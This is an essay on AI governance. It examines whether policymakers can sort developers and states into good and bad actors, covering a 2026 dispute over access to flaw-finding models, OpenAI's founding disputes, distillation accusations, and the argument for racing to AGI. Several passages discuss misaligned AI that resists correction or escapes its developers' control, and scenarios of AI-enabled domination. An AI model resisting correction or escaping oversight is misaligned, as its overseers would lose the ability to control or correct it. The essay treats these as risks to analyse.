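# Good Actors and Bad Actors in the Governance of Powerful AI

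## What the framing says and what follows from it

Arguments about AI policy often depend on dividing developers, states and users into good actors and bad actors. Good actors are those the speaker expects to handle powerful AI carefully and use it for ends most people could accept. Bad actors are those the speaker expects to use it to harm, dominate or repress others, or to ignore the danger it poses to others.

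In June 2026 the US government acted on such a division. The American AI company Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model that can find flaws in software, and was offering Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions, to vetted organisations. On 12 June officials ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the officials feared hostile actors would "jailbreak" the models by wording requests to get past their safeguards. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. They feared it would weaken American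 cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Nobody in this quarrel doubted that some people ought to have such a tool and others ought not.

### Two claims in one

The framing that both sides shared combines two claims. The holder claim is that whether powerful AI turns out well depends mainly on who holds it. The sorting claim is that policymakers can tell good holders from bad ones in advance, reliably enough to act on. People tend to assert both together, but a person can accept either one without the other. Someone might think it matters enormously which government first has a very powerful system, but that nobody can say which government would behave well with it. Someone else might be quite sure who the bad actors are and think this is irrelevant, because the danger comes from the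 system itself.

The more powerful an AI is, the more it matters who controls it. Fable and Mythos are frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so the label passes to new systems as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also applies the term "frontier AI" to the agents and robots that developers build on such models. Many developers are trying to build still more capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would exceed AGI, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A hostile government could do a lot of damage with an AI that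 is good at finding software flaws, but with a superintelligence it might never have to give up power again. Much of the framing's influence on people comes from that second prospect, even when the immediate dispute is about software bugs.

The holder claim does fit software bugs well. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced an early version of Mythos in April 2026 and reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The same discovery by the same model would lead a maintainer to write a patch and a criminal to crash machines. Anthropic drew the natural conclusion that capabilities "dangerous in the wrong hands" are also invaluable for finding and fixing flaws.

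But the example works only if the model does what its holder asks. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If the system is weak, its owner has a faulty product, but if it is strong enough to resist correction, the owner's character may hardly matter, because even a conscientious laboratory cannot direct a system it has lost control of. So the more likely severe misalignment is, the less of the outcome the holder claim can explain.

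### Competition and caution

In the 2021 Cold Takes essay *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, named two ways of looking at AI that could automate scientific and technological progress and so set off an explosion of new inventions. In the competition frame, the main concern is who will be positioned to benefit first, because that government or company will make the crucial decisions about everything that follows. In the caution frame, the main concern is haste, because many of the worst outcomes come from building such a system too fast or too carelessly, whoever does it. A later essay on the same blog, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, summarises the competition frame as a concern about whether "the right or the wrong people" build powerful AI first, and the caution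 frame as a concern about whether "we screw things up and all lose".

Karnofsky ranked possible futures under the caution frame. He put misaligned AI, with humanity sidelined or extinct, at the bottom. He ranked two outcomes slightly higher: a scramble for influence, and perhaps war, between rival coalitions whose AI can copy itself without limit, or permanent rule by one person. A negotiated settlement between countries came next, and the best future was one with enough coordination to put off any irreversible step while people work out what they want. The ranking barely considers who wins, but in a footnote he allows that the scramble could turn out worse than misalignment if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering. This is a concession to the competition frame, because it means that some holders of power could be worse than losing control to a machine.

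The two frames lead to conflicting advice, and people who hold one often see the other side's priorities as harmful. People who think in terms of competition often want to move as fast as possible, steer investment towards AI in less authoritarian countries, and speed up the laboratories whose leaders they trust. They also tend to favour an adversarial foreign policy. People who think in terms of caution would discourage governments and investors from spending heavily on AI research, ask laboratories to think hard before publishing or scaling up their work, and try to build trust between the major powers.

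With the flaw-finding model, an adviser focused on competition would urge the trusted company to build the next version before a Chinese rival does. A cautious adviser would ask whether anyone should train it yet. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at breaking into software to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so a laboratory that tries to build a model that is better at programming may also get one that is better at breaking into software. The cautious adviser would therefore find it hard to slow the dangerous skill without slowing the useful one.

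Karnofsky expected the competition frame to attract more support than it deserves. People find it more stirring to help the good guys beat the bad guys than to help everyone avoid an impersonal disaster, and the actions the frame suggests are exciting and often lucrative. The fear of falling behind a frightening rival is also visceral, while the dangers that call for caution are abstract, and misalignment in particular sounds like science fiction. He also expected people to be overconfident about which countries and organisations are the good guys. When he considered which governments were least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's power, he could not name any he felt great about.

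Most of these reasons, such as the frame being thrilling or profitable, would lead people to believe in the competition frame whether or not it was true, so they don't show that it is false. The point about overconfidence, however, bears directly on the sorting claim. If people routinely misjudge who the good actors are, a policy of helping the good actors will sometimes help the wrong ones, even if the holder decides everything.

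Karnofsky put "serious weight on both frames", competition and caution, and was unsure which mattered more. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, another Cold Takes essay, he called it "enormously important" who leads. He reasoned that AI might compress hundreds of years of technological progress into a few months, in which case a country with a few months' lead would in effect be centuries ahead. He also noted that a cautious person might want one country to hurry now, so that it gains a lead big enough to slow down later.

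Which frame a government should adopt depends largely on how hard misalignment is to prevent. Those who think it very hard tend to favour caution, because rushing would then raise the odds of the worst outcome for everyone. Those who think it easy, or think the idea confused, tend to assume that whoever builds advanced AI first will be able to use it, so the only question left for them is who that will be. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 per cent to above 95 per cent, with answers spread throughout that range. Specialists who disagreed this much could not have told a government which frame to adopt.

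### Three policies from the same framing

A government that accepted both claims would still have to choose a policy. It could try to ensure that good actors win the race, keep the capability out of bad actors' hands, or distribute it widely among good actors. Each policy depends on a further assumption about the technology, and people who agree on who the bad actors are can still disagree about those assumptions.

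To win the race, the well-intentioned country or company has to develop the flaw-finding model first and keep improving it. It can then repair its own software before its rivals have anything as good. Anthropic made this argument when it announced the model, writing that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". The argument also depends on being first bringing a lasting advantage, as it would if a lead of a few months were equivalent to a lead of centuries. If rivals catch up within the year, being first provides little more than a head start on the repairs.

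Denying access means keeping the model from anyone likely to attack with it, whoever is ahead. Anthropic did this in April, when it limited the early version to its launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and some 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The government did it far more bluntly in June. Both were responding to a worry about the worst user, which grows with the damage a single user can do. Karnofsky cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of home biology tools that would let anybody with basic training kill millions. In such a world, a policy that kept out nearly all the bad actors would still fail.

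Denial works only if someone can hold the capability back, and open weights put that in doubt. The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training, and when a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. On that estimate, denial would delay access by months. Tom Uren reported in Lawfare in June 2026 that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four English-speaking allies, no longer thought it possible to limit AI's offensive cyber abilities to benign actors.

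The remaining policy is to arm as many defenders as possible. Joshua Saxe made the case during the June dispute, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. In his experience, testers hired to break into a company's network succeed alarmingly often, so attackers already had the upper hand and gain little from finding more flaws. Defenders are short of labour, and AI might one day give them a hundred software agents for every human engineer. He would therefore open frontier models to junior engineers, hobbyists and graduate students as well as large firms. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also calls for widespread deployment, but pairs it with trusted access programmes and an effective process for fixing what the models find. The extra premise here is that defenders gain more from the tool than attackers do. Saxe's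 main evidence is that AI had not yet produced a visible surge in successful attacks. That evidence is relevant, but it comes from the models attackers had used until then, and Mythos was supposed to be much more capable.

Racing is broadly compatible with either of the other two policies. Anthropic argued for an American lead while restricting its model, and the security leaders who wanted the restrictions lifted complained that the ban had put America's AI leadership at risk, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). But denying access conflicts with arming the defenders, because attackers and defenders ask the model for much the same thing. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said the ability that seemed to have alarmed the White House was writing a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real.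 Attackers can use it as a blueprint for a break-in, and security teams use it to understand what they have to fix. By Anthropic's account, the supposed jailbreak consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a codebase and repair its flaws. An official who wants to keep that answer from attackers also has to keep it from defenders who make the same request, unless someone has checked beforehand who the users are. And a government that wants every hospital and volunteer programmer to have the tool will have to give access to people nobody has checked.

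Both camps were worried about the same bad actors. A Reuters story, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), which Aaj TV carried, mentions concern about misuse by military intelligence in China and Russia. Stamos told Axios that it was foolish to shut down America's best capabilities while the Chinese were stockpiling vulnerabilities. The camps still disagreed about the ban because they disagreed about what those actors could already do. The letter's signatories maintained that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could do what had alarmed the government. If so, the ban denied attackers very little. But this argument also creates a problem for the signatories, because defenders could have used those other models too. They can answer that many models could do this one thing while Fable and Mythos were better overall, but then attackers would have wanted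 Fable and Mythos for the same reason.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) try to combine the two policies by putting them in sequence. They aim to widen the gap between defenders' and attackers' capabilities, which they call differential access. Restricting the model comes first and gives defenders time to prepare, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Based on past trends, they expect open-weight models to lag by about eight months. During those months, governments and companies would identify the most important defenders, turn the raw model into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to help install them. They acknowledge that the restriction delays the model's benefits, makes the developer's claims hard to check, and divides the world into haves and have-nots.

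In October 2026 Anthropic moved partly in this direction by opening three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. This admits many more defenders than a list of launch partners did. It helps less with the water utilities, port authorities and small hospitals that Ee and Kraprayoon worry about most, because they often lack the staff to use such a model even when they have access.

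## What makes an actor good or bad

Before Anthropic admits a security professional to one of its access tiers, someone has to decide that the applicant is a good actor. Governments make the same judgement about companies and one another. The term "good actor" covers at least five properties, and an actor can easily have some without the rest.

### Five properties

Aims are what the actor wants powerful AI for. Competence at safety is the ability to build a system that does what its developers intended, and to contain it when it doesn't. Incentives are the rewards and penalties that influence the actor regardless of its aims, such as profit, votes or the fear that a rival will get ahead. Accountability is the ability of people affected by the actor's AI to find out what the actor is doing and make it stop or pay for the damage. Stability is how well the other four would hold up under a new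 chief executive, owner or government.

People usually call someone a good actor because of their aims, but someone with good aims can still lack competence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity. In July 2017 its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, another co-founder, that the team would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August". Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause errors in a neural network. Researchers still have not solved the problem, and the jailbreaks that alarmed US officials in June 2026 exploit a related weakness. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, also a co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve AI safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. OpenAI (2024) published both emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*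 while Musk was suing the company. It had reason to pick messages that helped its case, but these two predictions did little to help it. Both men seem to have meant what they wrote, and developers that confident may skip precautions that a more cynical rival would take.

Incentives can conflict with people's aims without changing those aims. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Sam Altman that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions. They had avoided pressing the question of who would control AGI because their shares looked good enough.

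Selfish motives can also produce good results. *Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward*, an essay from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, gives the example of the leading laboratories' agreement to outside safety testing. The laboratories wanted to improve their image, but the agreement raised standards across the industry. The essay calls the reverse "misguided idealism", such as releasing a powerful open model out of a belief in openness and thereby helping scammers. It recommends judging motive and effect separately and rewarding the useful action. That works for decisions whose effects show up quickly, but a government deciding whether to let a company train a dangerous model has to judge before there are any effects.

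A careful company may also lose control of its product. Anthropic asked for rules on how the US Defense Department would use its models, which is some evidence of care. But such rules protect people only while the government respects them. In June 2026 officials made the company cut off its customers, and a government willing to go further could take the models, after which the company's character would matter little. OpenAI's founders anticipated this in 2017. Brockman's plan for the organisation went from nonprofit to for-profit to "Government project", with question marks for the date. Anyone who trusts an AI company is therefore also trusting its government, including future governments.

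Democracies are more accountable than one-party states, though not to everyone. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had nothing to do with, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police presumably wanted to catch thieves, and they answered to an elected city government. Williams sued, and a 2024 settlement limited how the police could use the software. A resident of a one-party state could not expect that much, but the limits came four years after the arrest. The Independent's *AI isn’t falling into the wrong hands*, a 2023 opinion piece, pointed out that the early victims of faulty face recognition and deepfake pornography came from marginalised groups, including women and people of colour, who had little voice in the debate over AI. A government can answer to its voters as a whole without answering to the people it watches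 most, and foreigners under surveillance usually have no vote.

### Laboratories founded on distrust

If anyone can tell a good AI developer from a bad one, it should be the people who have founded and run them. Their private messages, many of which Musk's lawsuit made public, show them trying to make that distinction.

Demis Hassabis and others founded the British laboratory DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "someone other than Google" should do it first if it was going to happen anyway. OpenAI launched that December, and on the day of the announcement Musk told the new staff that bigger organisations outgunned them but "we have right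 on our side". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message he wrote two months later, saying that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reports that fear of Hassabis recurs throughout the trial documents.

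The founders made OpenAI a nonprofit partly because they feared Google, and at first they tried to make it trustworthy through its rules. Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. But by 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. That July, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," and thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed a for-profit company starting in 2018.

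Musk then asked for a majority of the shares, the job of chief executive and "initial control" of the company. He said his control would soon fall to about a quarter of the votes on a larger board. Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September 2017 they wrote that the deal gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that it mattered to him a great deal. They shared his worry that Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship, and thought it made no sense to choose a structure that would let Musk do the same.

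In the same email, the writers said they did not understand why Altman wanted to be chief executive so badly, since his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk answered within ten minutes that this was the final straw. He said he would stop funding them until they committed to the nonprofit, because otherwise he was a fool giving them free money to create a startup.

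Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In 2021 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, founded Anthropic with several colleagues who also disagreed with OpenAI's direction. Musk started xAI in March 2023, after complaining that OpenAI had become a closed company run for profit.

OpenAI's structure kept changing. In January 2018 Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool, and wrote that to keep it they must try their best to remain a nonprofit, because their duty was to humanity. Fourteen months later OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit and with a cap on profits. Altman later described the cap as a way to give AGI to humanity, and added that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. The board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals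 internal turmoil* notes that he came back after the board that had ousted him was replaced. A 2025 restructuring ended the nonprofit board's sole control over the for-profit arm, a change that Fortune (2026) described as central to Musk's lawsuit. By May 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

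The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed anyone. After a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. OpenAI maintained that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit. Brockman's email expresses an intention, not a promise, and Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure as early as November 2015. But whether or not anyone broke their word, an outsider who supported OpenAI in 2018 because of its structure would have had to reconsider in 2019, 2023 and 2025.

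The record of OpenAI's founders gives little reason to hope that anyone can pick out the good laboratory. They had negotiated with each other for months, with far more information than a regulator is likely to get, and they could not agree. Even Brockman and Sutskever, who had written down their doubts about Altman together, later disagreed about him. Sutskever voted to fire him in 2023, and Brockman resigned in protest and returned with him. This record does not show that insiders cannot identify good actors at all. Musk feared that he was funding a startup, and OpenAI did become an enormously valuable company. The founders might also all have been right about one another, in which case nobody at these companies deserved to be trusted with AGI.

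The judges also had something to gain, since most of those who found an existing laboratory untrustworthy later ran, or tried to run, its replacement. The Independent's piece had criticized executives who saw good AI, meaning their own, as the only way to stop bad AI.

Musk's opinion of Anthropic changed even faster. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk leased the company a giant supercomputer in May 2026, after accusing it in February of hating Western civilisation. In a post that Willison quotes, Musk explained that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and was impressed by their work to ensure that its model Claude was good for humanity. Analysts who spoke to Roytburg attributed the change to the prospectus that his company SpaceX was about to publish for investors. Perhaps both are true. If the meetings changed his mind, he hadn't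 looked closely at Anthropic before first judging it. If the prospectus did, neither judgment tells an outsider much about the company. Musk also reserved the right to take the computing power back, so he didn't treat his new opinion as final.

### Copying a rival's model

Musk's testimony in the trial also complicated a dispute between the United States and China. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On 30 April 2026 Musk admitted that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). TechRound reported that he told OpenAI's lawyer, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies."

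In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accepts that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objects to the scale of these campaigns, the targeting of restricted capabilities and the evasion of American companies' rules. According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and distillation was the core of their development. Moonshot allegedly drew on several models, including Fable 5, which the US government had forced Anthropic to switch off in June.

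China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if it acted against the firms. The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears.

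Part of the disagreement is about rules. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, gives an example from openly published academic work. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to improve an Alibaba model. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some collection of American outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side said it was open to acting on theft but made no commitments. A US official said Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese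 developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

If everything in the advisory is true, the six companies were willing to break their suppliers' terms and hide it, which is a good reason for those suppliers not to trust them as customers. Their conduct would also be some evidence of their incentives, since copying is attractive to a developer that cannot buy enough advanced chips. It would be much weaker evidence of what they want AI for or how carefully they test it. A developer that copies a rival's skills may not copy the rival's safeguards, but someone would have to examine the resulting model to find out.

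Breaking a rival's terms doesn't cleanly distinguish Chinese companies from US ones either, because xAI had also distilled a competitor's model. US officials can reply that the Chinese campaigns were larger and more deceptive. That would be a fair distinction if true, but Musk said only "partly", so we don't know how much xAI copied, and the advisory covers only Chinese companies.

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports another Reuters finding, which is more relevant to judging aims. A review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. American officials have good reason to worry about this, but the US military also uses American models, which is why Anthropic wanted rules for that use. Military use shows who is an adversary, but whether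 that adversary is also a bad actor depends on how one judges each government's aims.

### Risk without consent

A developer with admirable aims, real skill and sensible incentives could still face the complaint that nobody asked it to take the risk. Suppose a laboratory's staff sincerely estimate a 1 per cent chance that their system will kill everyone. They might accept that gamble for themselves because the system could also cure diseases. Across eight billion people, however, it amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, and the staff's sincerity doesn't give them the right to decide for the others, almost none of whom had a say.

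The objection holds even if the system works. An AI that faithfully serves its builder could give that builder's values an enormous advantage over everyone else's, and people with other values might not care that the builder meant well. A rival government would also struggle to verify that the system was as benign as its makers claimed, and might treat it as a weapon. Kreps told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Musk trial had exposed a disconnect between the people building these systems and many of the people expected to live and work alongside them. On this view, the public was not a party to the trial, which was a dispute over which of two builders had behaved worse.

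Defenders of AI development answer that all this is equally true of other technologies that changed the world. Nobody voted on the steam engine, and industrialisation ruined many livelihoods before it raised most people's standard of living. Requiring everyone's consent would have blocked it. Liberal societies generally let people build and sell things within the law, and change the law when harm appears. Refusing to build AI also harms people who did not consent, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI would have found. And if one company makes an AI that serves only the company, a competitor can win its customers with one that serves them.

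This reply defeats the demand for unanimous consent, a standard no society applies to anything important. It is weaker against a demand for some public say, because railways, medicines and nuclear plants all eventually had regulators who could refuse permission. It also relies on people being able to correct mistakes. Car makers added seat belts after people had died in crashes, but nobody could make a similar correction after losing control of a superintelligence. Earlier inventions left their owners dependent on workers and soldiers who could refuse orders, and sufficiently capable AI might end that dependence.

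The weight this objection deserves depends on how likely an irreversible disaster is and how quickly AI will outpace the institutions that could respond, both of which are disputed. Elections and courts can govern AI roughly as they did cars if progress is slow and failures are small, but if progress is fast, the builders will have made the decision before most people know there was one. The length of a delay also matters, because six months would deprive patients of far less than ten years would. Someone who accepts the comparison with industrialisation can therefore still support a short pause for public scrutiny.

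### What outsiders can observe

The distinction between good and bad actors still has a good deal of truth in it. A group that announces its wish to kill as many people as possible differs from a hospital that wants to fix its software, and a policy that ignored the difference would be absurd. Cases this clear are common enough to make sorting actors into good and bad worthwhile. The hard cases are in between, such as a rich laboratory competing with another or a government that has both a police force and an intelligence service.

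Outsiders can partly see how actors differ, and they learn more from what an actor gives up or risks than from its mission statement. Anthropic gave up customers when it limited its early version of Mythos to selected organisations, and it risked annoying a powerful customer when it asked for rules on military use. Takshashila's essay explains the second choice partly by self-interest, since Anthropic sells itself as the safe developer. That makes the choice weaker evidence of good character, but still useful evidence, because a company with a reputation to lose has a reason to keep behaving well for as long as customers care how it behaves.

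The five properties also differ in how easy they are to check. Outside testers can measure some of a developer's competence by trying to break its safeguards. Its ownership and financing reveal a lot about its incentives, and its legal documents show who can dismiss its leaders or block a release. Most people mean a developer's aims when they call it a good actor, but aims are the hardest property to observe and the easiest to fake. Nobody can observe stability in advance, so a regulator can only repeat the other checks, especially after a change of ownership or leadership.

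A government can therefore learn enough to prefer some developers to others on particular points, but not enough to trust any of them indefinitely. Brockman and Sutskever were in a similar position in 2017. They could not know what Musk would do with an AGI, but they could see from the terms he offered that nobody would be able to stop him.

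## The argument that well-intentioned developers must get there first

In 2015, Sam Altman argued for developing AI before Google did, on the assumption that somebody would develop it anyway. Many American officials and AI executives now make the same argument about China. Its best advocates think AI is dangerous enough that careful people should develop it before careless or cruel ones do.

### The case for racing

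Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays with a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". He expected AI to take over AI research and then advance quickly from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. He predicted that this would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", a passage Katzke and Futerman quote in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify the essence of the view as his claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

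Aschenbrenner also argued that the United States needed a comfortable lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead of its rival can stop for six months to fix a dangerous system and still be ahead, but if its lead is only two months, it has to choose between fixing the system and keeping the lead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a strategy along these lines in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and scale up AI quickly. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that took its side. Eventually even its adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and the democracies had no serious rival.

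Amodei explained the fear behind the strategy in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. If one country's military controlled them and nobody else had anything like them, he thinks a war would resemble one between humans and mice. He also worries that an autocracy could use AI against its own citizens. Armed drones would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse, and an AI that read every message in the country could list the government's opponents, including those who had never openly criticised it.

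Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first on his list of threats because China combines strong AI, autocratic rule and a working surveillance state. Democracies that compete in AI come next, since they could turn the same tools on their own citizens, and he also lists AI companies. He would arm democracies with AI but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies in Amodei's essay were more valuable than its warnings. The remedy that matters most for the race is to stop selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei thinks this could slow autocracies by a few years, giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

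Racing could save lives by bringing cures earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also mention that researchers may learn little from weak models about how to control strong ones, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety research too.

The whole argument has six premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever the good actors do.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
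3. Policymakers can tell which developers and states are the good ones.
4. The good ones will control what they build.
5. Racing will leave them careful enough to do so.
6. No agreement between rivals can replace racing.

Even insiders find it hard to identify good actors, as OpenAI's founders did. Whether a developer in a hurry stays careful and keeps control depends on incentives and engineering. The other three premises concern whether rivals would build powerful AI anyway, what they could do if they finished first, and whether they would keep an agreement.

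### Whether rivals would build it anyway

In his January essay, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple, essentially data and computing power, that if one company declines to build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". Even if every company in the democracies slowed down, he expects that authoritarian countries would keep going.

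Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies follow money and regulation changes where the money is. He is right within a single country, but this is a weaker answer to the claim about China, since an American safety law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Karpf also points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. That doesn't make the premise that AI is inevitable false, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

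The premise is easier to challenge on timing. Even if someone will eventually build superintelligence, a good actor has reason to hurry only if a rival would otherwise overtake it. Amodei himself thinks governments can affect when that happens. His plan to withhold chips assumes they can delay China by a few years, though he doubts they can delay it longer.

Researchers also disagree about whether China was racing at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a race as AI development whose main goal is to reach AGI before anyone else. In 2025 they thought no such race was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models had open weights. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investments supported the idea that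 it was racing to AGI. If China was not racing, an American push to reach AGI first could start a race.

This evidence is more than a year old, and the distillation campaigns that US agencies described in September 2026 suggest that Chinese companies badly want to catch up. But a company may copy a rival's model just to have a good product to sell, so the campaigns are weak evidence of whether Beijing would turn down an offer of mutual restraint.

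This premise is also in tension with the next one. A simpler recipe makes it more certain that someone will follow it, but it also lets others catch up sooner with whoever did it first. Someone who believes both that anyone can build powerful AI nearly as fast as the leader and that the leader will dominate the world needs to explain how a short lead becomes decisive.

### How much a lead would be worth

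Amodei reasons that each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the countries left behind. Powerful AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without a single moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so.

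Katzke and Futerman agree that a decisive advantage would require something this drastic. AI would have to produce a large, sudden increase in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it. AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single leap would be enough. If AI capability progressed through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The advantage may therefore depend on getting far ahead, and rivals have several ways to prevent that. They can steal the leader's model, or distil it by training their own model on its outputs. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, where level five means keeping out the most capable states. Rivals can also sabotage the leader's data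 centres, and they have a strong incentive to do so if they think they are about to lose everything.

Even a large lead in software would have to become a lead in weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. An army needs many drones and other weapons, and robots that could build them fast are arriving slowly. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination, and why energy, manufacturing, minerals and alliances would stop mattering.

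The best answer is still that AI will speed up its own development, and it has become stronger since 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors, but he says this is happening across the industry. A lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its followers, and a follower that steals the leader's model benefits from the leader's acceleration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very fast progress makes it more likely that nobody will be in control, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone.

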